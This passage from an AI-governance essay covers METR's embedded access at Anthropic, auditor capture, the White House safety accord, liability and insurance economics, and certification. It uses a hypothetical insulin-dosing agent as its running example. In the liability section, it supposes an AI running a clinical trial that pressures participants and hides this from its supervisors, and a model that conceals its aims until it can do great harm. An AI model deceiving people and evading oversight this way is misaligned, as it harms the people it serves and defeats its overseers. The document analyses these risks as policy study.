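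METR had far more access for its next assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

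This kind of secrecy is normal in auditing, but it leaves readers dependent on METR alone, with no second check like the readings that technicians took in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the auditor's work, but only at AAL-3.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR has this deeper access because of a proposal Dario Amodei made in September. He proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

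Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and workspace. It cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Embedded evaluators can notice things that visitors miss, such as a rule that everyone ignores, and they are present when a training run goes wrong. They also suit a field in which models change faster than anyone can arrange a formal audit.

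Auditors risk capture, in which they come to share the outlook of the people they audit. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

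METR's record is some evidence that it has not been captured, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published the May review or called the August report far from adequate. But METR agreed to do both before its staff moved in, and capture tends to be gradual, so the record is only weak evidence of how METR will behave after two years.

The point about authority is harder to answer, because it would hold even if everyone at METR were incorruptible. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and Anthropic would be most tempted to do so when METR had found something serious. The embarrassment this would cause offers some protection, but a law giving evaluators a right of entry would offer much more. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, though they admit that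 a long one might exclude too many of the few qualified people.

### Auditors by 31 December

The American government has so far preferred promises from AI developers to a right to inspect them. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, and as a continuation of self-regulation.

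The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

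Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor and negotiate access to a frontier developer's secrets. The companies may well choose firms they already work with. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), nothing in the accord prevents this, because it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two developers could both keep the promise, one by opening its records to a team of specialists for six months and the other by paying the consultants who designed its controls to spend two weeks on a single product.

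The companies could each publish their auditor's contract without waiting for a law to require it, including the fee, the scope, the access and any right to edit or block the findings. A hospital could then see which kind of audit it was relying on.

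## Liability and insurance

Unlike an auditor, a court can make the developer pay for harm caused by a fault in the insulin agent. The prospect of paying gives the developer an incentive to look for faults that no auditor has found. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the developer stands to lose.

### How much safety a firm would buy

Economists' standard model of accident law has a firm choose its safety spending, x, to minimise

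x + p(x) × L

where p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending and L is what the firm expects to pay if the accident happens. If L equals the full harm, the firm weighs each dollar of safety against the harm it prevents, and the amount that suits the firm also suits society.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that spending x on safety makes its probability p(x) = 1% × exp(−x / $1bn). With no safety spending the risk is 1%, and each extra $1 billion cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. In billions of dollars, the total cost to society is x + 10e^(−x). This is lowest when 10e^(−x) = 1, so the best x is ln 10, or about $2.3 billion. That spending cuts the risk to 0.1% and the expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion.

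If the developer can lose at most $100 billion, because a larger judgment would bankrupt it, its own cost is x + e^(−x), which is lowest when x is zero. The first dollar spent on safety saves it only one dollar in expected payments, and each later dollar saves less, so it spends nothing, even if it knows that a court will hold it liable. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for the harm it might cause and so has too little reason to prevent it. The term usually describes a company with no money, but it also applies to this one, which has $100 billion.

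Real developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their customers and their own lives. The calculation isolates the incentive that liability adds.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay, if they faced a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly would not be, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and a stock market value in the trillions. Owners can lose the whole value of a company, so even the threat of a $1 trillion claim might give these four a strong incentive to prevent harm, but smaller developers are a greater worry.

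### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for harm it caused however careful it was. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Product liability applies to sellers of defective products. Depending on the state and the defect, an injured person may have to show that a safer design was feasible, or only that the product was less safe than consumers expect.

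Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only one of these that clearly applies to American AI developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability would also miss many harms from models that nobody sold or distributed, such as a model that its developer uses internally or that a thief has copied. For example, it would probably not have covered Anthropic's test incidents.

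Negligence can work better than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because it loses everything in either disaster, whereas under negligence it might owe nothing if it was careful.

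The earlier numbers show how far this advantage goes. Suppose courts treat the ideal $2.3 billion of spending as reasonable care.

| Most the developer can lose | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $200 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $400 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

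Under strict liability, a developer with $400 billion to lose minimizes its costs by spending $1.4 billion on care and facing $1 billion in expected payments. Under negligence, it can spend $2.3 billion on reasonable care and owe nothing, which is slightly cheaper. Developers switch to this option once they have about $370 billion to lose. A developer with only $100 billion to lose still spends nothing, because its expected payments of $1 billion are less than the cost of reasonable care.

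This assumes that courts know how much care is enough. Trout points out that they tend to compare a firm with the best practice in its industry, so a firm can escape liability when its whole industry is careless. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore prefers strict liability, which rewards a developer for inventing precautions that nobody yet uses. Ramakrishnan worries that it would also discourage useful releases, such as a model that helps defenders find flaws in software, because the developer would pay for all the harm and capture only some of the benefit. Weil would subsidise such benefits directly. The case for rewarding new precautions seems strong for frontier models, because their developers do not yet know how to make them safe, provided those developers can pay for the harm they cause.

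Either rule can discourage honesty. A developer that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds may create evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover the risks, and calls liability by itself "in certain respects perverse". The proposed remedy is a form of auditing in which government or neutral experts check that developers are investigating.

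### American cases and the new European rules

The leading American cases concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so there was no final ruling on whether the companies were at fault.

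The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who also died by suicide, alleges in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Another suit alleges that a man killed his mother after ChatGPT supported his delusion that she was plotting to kill him. Lawsuits like these can reveal a company's internal decisions even if the plaintiffs lose. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters the company more than the financial cost does.

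Ramakrishnan identifies two gaps in negligence law that courts could close. The first is that proving exactly what a developer did wrong is expensive, so Ramakrishnan argues that juries should be able to infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions. The second is that the law rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent might get nothing. A related California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

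The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control.

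The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data. It does not compensate a hospital for its own lost business. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Developers of frontier models are likely to rely on the defence because many of their models' faults are unexpected.

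### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for the risk of harms so large that no court could collect the damages. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses, to reflect that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

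That award would cover the risk only if a failure of this kind were certain to happen and reach court. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover it.

The idea can work for the developer with $100 billion to lose if near misses are common enough. Suppose they are ten times as likely as catastrophes and do little harm themselves, and that safety spending reduces both at the same rate. If a near miss costs the developer $90 billion in damages, its expected payments with no safety spending are 10% of $90 billion plus 1% of $100 billion, or $10 billion. That equals the expected harm to society, so the developer spends the ideal $2.3 billion on safety. If near misses were only as likely as catastrophes, the award would have to be $900 billion, which the developer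 could not pay.

Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. A model that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage might give none. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also conceded that developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk. Weil proposes setting damages according to how far preventing the smaller harm would also have prevented the larger one. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

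American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against an AI developer. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the participants' losses, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the losses or more will satisfy constitutional due process. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that some precedents support high multiples.

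On the jury's estimate, Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate catastrophic risk, and must do so before seeing how a system fails. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil adds that individual juries can be wrong as long as their estimates are not biased on average. But experts disagree greatly about these risks, and lowering the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. A developer could not plan around an award that depends so heavily on which expert the jury believes.

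### Insurers as private regulators

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Developers would then start paying for risk when they deployed a model, and would have to convince a cautious insurer that the model was safe. By February 2026, this requirement was one of three parts of Weil's framework, along with strict liability and punitive damages, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

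An insurer loses money when its customers cause accidents, so it has reason to make them more careful. It can inspect them (or read an auditor's report), charge riskier ones more, require customers to pay part of each loss, and refuse to insure anyone who ignores basic precautions. Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research. But a customer whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

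Trout works for an insurance company that specialises in AI, though the company did not pay for the research. Trout finds insurance most promising for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers can at least stop buying from a firm whose product hurts them. The insurer should also be a specialist. Almost all the successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, perhaps because members watch one another and share the benefits of research.

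Three cases show what insurers can and cannot price:

- **Nuclear power.** American insurers formed a pool that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges riskier ones more. A study in 1981 worked out from its premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth.
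- **Cyberattacks.** The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32.4% of premiums that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the pandemic.
- **Terrorism.** Before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. O'Hare Airport in Chicago saw the price of each dollar of cover rise more than 275-fold.

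Trout concludes that insurers price a danger well once they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail when they have not thought of it. Trout's cases are weaker evidence that insurers make anyone safer. Cyber insurers, for example, can profit without knowing which customers are careful, because they set average prices well and exclude the worst events from coverage. Trout cites better evidence from environmental law, where studies find that judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay the damages they might owe, take less care and that compulsory insurance can improve the outcome.

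Insurance would give the developer in the worked example little incentive to spend on safety. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million, and the first dollar of safety spending would lower the premium by only 20 cents. Trout agrees that insurers could do little about the largest developers' inability to pay, but hopes they would correct other problems, such as founders' overconfidence and companies' reluctance to fund safety research because their rivals would benefit too.

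Trout expects that if the law required many firms to carry about $100 million of cover each and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The law could instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer they do not individually own. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.

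Weil objects to one part of the nuclear model, the legal cap on plant operators' liability. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Weil therefore wants AI developers to bear the risk of even the worst outcomes.

### What AI policies exclude

Most insurance cover for AI at the end of 2025 was unintentional. According to Trout, few policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected existing ones to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. A technology company's professional liability policy might pay if an agent gave bad information, and general liability cover might pay if an agent injured someone while running a physical device.

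An insurer could still argue that it never agreed to cover AI, although courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. Insurers were already adding explicit exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. A few insurers had begun to sell policies that explicitly covered AI risks. Coverage for catastrophes was more limited, since policies almost always excluded acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and capped the payment for any one claim.

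The hospital may therefore learn very little from a supplier's insurance certificate. It needs to know whether the policy names AI, whether it covers injury to patients and how much it would pay if the same fault affected hundreds of them.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

Liability also affects what companies charge one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much safety data of their own to add, and then compete for customers. More data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

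Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its work helps every firm but it gets only part of the benefit through bargaining.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits that enforce a minimum | Improves if the minimum is above what the market would reach anyway | Lower profits; if too strict, the provider may leave the market |
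| Fines for accidents | Improves | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Improves if the money goes to the right companies | Cost to the public |

The subsidy should go to the firms as long as they still do their own safety work, because a modest subsidy to the provider at that stage could simply replace that work. Once the provider does so much that the firms have stopped, the subsidy should go to the provider.

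Tsoy also finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. For the hospital's agent, the total owed for an overdose would then matter more than how the developer and the supplier divide it. But the result assumes that the two can bargain over safety work as well as price, and that both can pay.

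The comparison assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes. Real audits miss things, so the model probably overstates how well they work. It applies better to a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice than to the $1 trillion disaster.

### Whether liability prevents harm

The evidence from older fields is mixed. Trout's review finds that product liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety, perhaps because companies already fear losing customers. In medicine, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after five American states limited malpractice damages.

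These studies mostly compare more liability with less, so they provide little evidence about the effect of having no liability. Doctors are also a special case, because their insurers pay most claims and often charge careful and careless doctors in the same specialty similar premiums. An AI developer that paid for its own mistakes might respond more strongly to liability. Still, the medical evidence gives reason to doubt that liability alone would make the insulin agent much safer.

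### Liability without trust

According to *Liability's Blind Spot*, an essay on AI in healthcare, patients might not trust the agent more even if liability did make it more trustworthy. Knowing that somebody will have to pay for a crash does not make a passenger trust a car with a known defect any more.

The essay adds that liability may even reduce trust, because lawsuits draw attention to failures and patients may suspect that a system gives the advice least likely to get its maker sued. The essay offers no data on how patients react, so this is plausible but not established.

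As an alternative, the essay recommends certification or a "just culture" like that of aviation, where investigators look for the cause of an accident without assigning blame, so that crews can admit mistakes. This would help reduce the secrecy that Ramakrishnan fears. But aviation has both a just culture and liability, since airlines carry some of the world's largest liability policies. A hospital could likewise report an overdose to investigators who assign no blame, while the patient claims compensation from the developer's insurer.

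## Certification and standards

A hospital can ask for a certificate before the insulin agent has treated anyone, whereas liability begins with an injury. The certificate may be a single page, but its value depends on a chain of work by several organisations:

1. A standards body writes down the requirements. A standard for insulin agents might set the largest acceptable share of patients with severely low blood sugar, and explain how to measure it.
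2. A certifier checks the product against the standard by testing it, inspecting the company or reading its documents. The technical name for this step is conformity assessment.
3. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and independent.
4. A market surveillance authority watches products already on sale. It collects accident reports and may buy a product to test it.
5. The certifier withdraws the certificate if the product stops meeting the standard, and the authority can order the product off the market.

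An update can change an insulin agent overnight, so without the last two steps a certificate may describe a product that no longer exists.

### Products, procedures and people

A product certificate would mean that the agent itself had passed a test. A management-system certificate means that a company follows certain procedures, and a personal certificate means that someone has the required knowledge, as a pilot's licence does. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a new European standard, EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

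Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, covers a company's management system. Auditors check that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own work. They do not test whether its model picks the right dose. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that a company could satisfy the standard and still sell a product with no measurable benefit. A supplier with this certificate may well be careful, but the certificate gives the hospital no direct evidence about the agent.

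### Why safe products need proof

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot recognise them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe insulin agent is worth $1 million to a hospital and an unsafe one is worth nothing. Half the agents on sale are safe. A safe one costs $600,000 to supply and an unsafe one $200,000.

A hospital that cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones will pay at most $500,000, the average value. At that price, the makers of safe agents would lose $100,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Hospitals then realise that only unsafe agents remain and stop buying, although each safe agent would have been worth $400,000 more than it cost to make.

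A certificate that hospitals believe lets the maker of a safe agent charge $1 million. The maker of an unsafe agent would gain even more from one, because its costs are lower. Raising the certifier's fee would therefore drive out makers of safe agents first, and only the test can keep out makers of unsafe ones. If an application costs $100,000 and a company must build its agent before applying, building an unsafe agent is profitable unless the certifier refuses more than 70% of them. If the certifier refuses 80%, as in the earlier calculation of a certificate's value, building one would lose money, so the test can affect what companies build as well as what hospitals buy.

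There is some evidence that AI buyers and investors have this problem. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a certificate, because describing a model's weaknesses helps the developer's rivals and anyone who wants to sue it, and the developer can avoid both by publishing little.

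Buyers can create demand for certificates even when no law requires them. SOC 2, an American scheme for checking how companies protect customers' data, became nearly compulsory because large corporate customers started asking their suppliers for it. Hospitals could do the same if they agreed on what to ask for.

### What a label does to trust

Patients would see a certification label rather than a technical report. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes research with colleagues on whether such labels affect people with no expertise in AI. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, who were chosen to match the census. In the survey, a label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy but did less for worries about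 how well a model performs, which would be the main worry with insulin.

Respondents answered questions about described situations, so the survey measured what they expected to do. Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust requires varying how good the AI is, which the survey did not do, so a label on a bad system might have raised trust just as much. The survey shows that a label can influence people, which makes a careless certifier more dangerous.

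People also disagree about who should issue labels. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some wanted a central body so that companies could not invent their own labels. Others liked being able to use the certification software and check the results themselves, which may suit an engineer but is not something a patient can do.

### A certifier paid by the seller

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that an honest certifier can profit by revealing almost nothing. Suppose the value of insulin agents to a hospital is spread evenly from zero to $1 million, there is only one certifier, and hospitals assume the worst about any agent without a certificate.

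If the certifier publishes each agent's exact value, sellers of poor agents have little reason to pay for certification. Its most profitable single fee is $500,000, which half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of $250,000 per agent on the market. If it gives every agent the same certificate instead, hospitals will pay $500,000, the average value, for a certified agent and nothing for an uncertified one. Every seller is then willing to pay up to $500,000 for the certificate, so the certifier earns twice as much without giving hospitals any information about an agent's value.

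If some agents do more harm than good, the certifier gains by refusing to certify them, because including them would reduce what hospitals pay for the rest. The certificate then means only that an agent is better than no agent. This happens in the model even though nobody lies or makes a mistake, and hospitals understand what the certificate means.

Competition among certifiers can improve certification, because the maker of an excellent agent would pay a rival certifier for a more precise grade, but it can also make certification worse, because sellers can choose the most lenient certifier.

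### Boeing, PIP and the rating agencies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The FAA is a public agency with wide powers to demand information, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, including the result of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result "catastrophic".

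The FAA also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX too late. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a repair there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond to the malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. PIP paid its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, which was a "notified body", the European Union's name for a certifier that a national government has approved to check products. TÜV visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always with notice, and never tested an implant or examined the purchase records that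 could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusually high number of ruptures. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the rules had not generally required TÜV to make surprise visits or test implants unless it had reason for suspicion. A law passed that year now requires at least one surprise visit every five years.

A credit rating works like a certificate that a borrower will probably repay a debt. Before 2008, banks paid agencies such as Moody's to rate securities built from thousands of home loans. The agencies relied on loan data from the banks without checking it, and a bank that disliked a proposed rating could go to another agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

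Payment by sellers only partly explains why the credit ratings of mortgage securities failed. Companies also paid the agencies to rate corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The agencies had decades of data on corporate bonds, and no single company provided much of their income. Mortgage securities were newer, and a few banks provided much of the business. Frontier AI is closer to mortgage securities because its systems have short track records and a certifier would have very few potential clients.

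In all three cases the certifier relied on information that the seller had selected. Independent funding improved pollution audits in Gujarat, but it would not have given the FAA a simulator result that Boeing kept to itself. A certifier also needs to take its own samples and talk to staff without their managers present.

### Why flying became so safe

The 737 MAX crashes were failures in a system with an excellent safety record. The statistician Arnold Barnett and colleagues estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

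Certification deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved. But when an accident reveals a fault, regulators can require a repair to every aircraft of the same type, and ground them all if the repair is not ready. In the United States, accident investigators work for a separate agency, so they can criticise the certifier. Crashes are also very hard to hide, and airlines are expert buyers whose own pilots fly the aircraft.

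The success therefore owes much to what happens after certification. Oversight of AI is weak at this stage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, and no general requirement for organisations to monitor the systems they use. A hospital that discovered a dangerous dosing error might tell its supplier, and other hospitals might never hear of it.

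### Europe's first AI standard

The European Union has gone furthest in building a certification chain for AI. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, but companies often assess their own compliance. The table combines the Act's 2024 procedures with the dates from a 2026 amendment.

| System | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
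| Biometric identification | The provider or a notified body if the provider follows harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No certifier; the European Commission supervises developers | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

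In the self-checking procedure, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, the provider verifies its own quality management system, reviews its own technical documents and confirms that its development process matches them, without any outside check. An insulin agent would probably need a notified body anyway, because medical-device law already requires one for software with risks like these. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies. The notified body examines the quality system and the technical documents, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. It can demand access to the trained model only if other evidence has proved insufficient, so it may discover too late that the documents describe the model badly.

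If a company follows a "harmonised standard", one that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the lack of standards became one reason for delaying the high-risk rules.

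By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready. It covers the provider's quality management system, so it changes rather little for a hospital, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a statement by the bodies that wrote the standard, says, "This standard changes everything." A sound quality system matters, but having a certified one did not make PIP's products safe. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight, which deal more directly with the AI system itself, were still in preparation.

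CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an attempt to finish standards faster. If a draft gets enough support at the public enquiry stage, the standards bodies may skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. This gives companies a standard to follow sooner, but the first edition could contain a known fault.

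Standards for frontier models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption that they comply with the law.

### A standards body for frontier models

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to oversee the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google DeepMind would be subject to it. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts.

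The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and would check for signs of deception. They would change perhaps every three months, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

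Keeping the tests secret and making a pass compulsory would address several of the problems with seller-paid certification. The 30-day review period is less convincing. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, whereas 30 days is roughly enough for the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, at which most of a company's statements go unchecked.

The companies' own plan lacks the legal backing that helps make FINRA, the body it is based on, effective. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies intend to launch a body with no government oversight by early 2027, after a plan for federal supervision stalled. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided. American law requires most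 brokers to join FINRA, a government agency supervises its rules, and FINRA can expel a broker from the business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the body's verdict.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for governments and civil society to help write the standards. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless it comes with a duty to fix faults and a way to tell affected people about failed checks. A voluntary body could still develop useful test methods that a regulator might later adopt, but a hospital should not treat its approval as a licence.

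### Certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, argues that certificates should cover what happens when people use a system. It compares ten existing schemes, laws and tools and finds that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. It proposes several grades of certificate. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, and higher ones would require stronger proof of good outcomes. The precedent is LEED, an American scheme that certifies green buildings at four levels.

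A graded certificate would suit the insulin agent. It could show how long patients stay in the target blood-sugar range compared with similar patients whose doctors choose the doses. Grades would also give makers a reason to do better than the minimum, and hospitals would learn more from them than from the single pass in Lizzeri's model.

The proposal works less well for rare disasters, because a good record can rule them out only after millions of doses, and waiting for a catastrophe before withdrawing a certificate would be unacceptable. The paper also argues that developers already produce much of the evidence, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. This is too optimistic for frontier models, because their developers have no evidence that could rule out a hidden objective.

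### Danger before the product is finished

Korzekwa's objection to treating AI like an ordinary product also applies to outcome-based certificates. Product safety rules depend on someone being able to examine a finished product and decide whether to release it. Korzekwa argues that nobody can yet make that judgement reliably for advanced AI, and that serious harm can begin during development.

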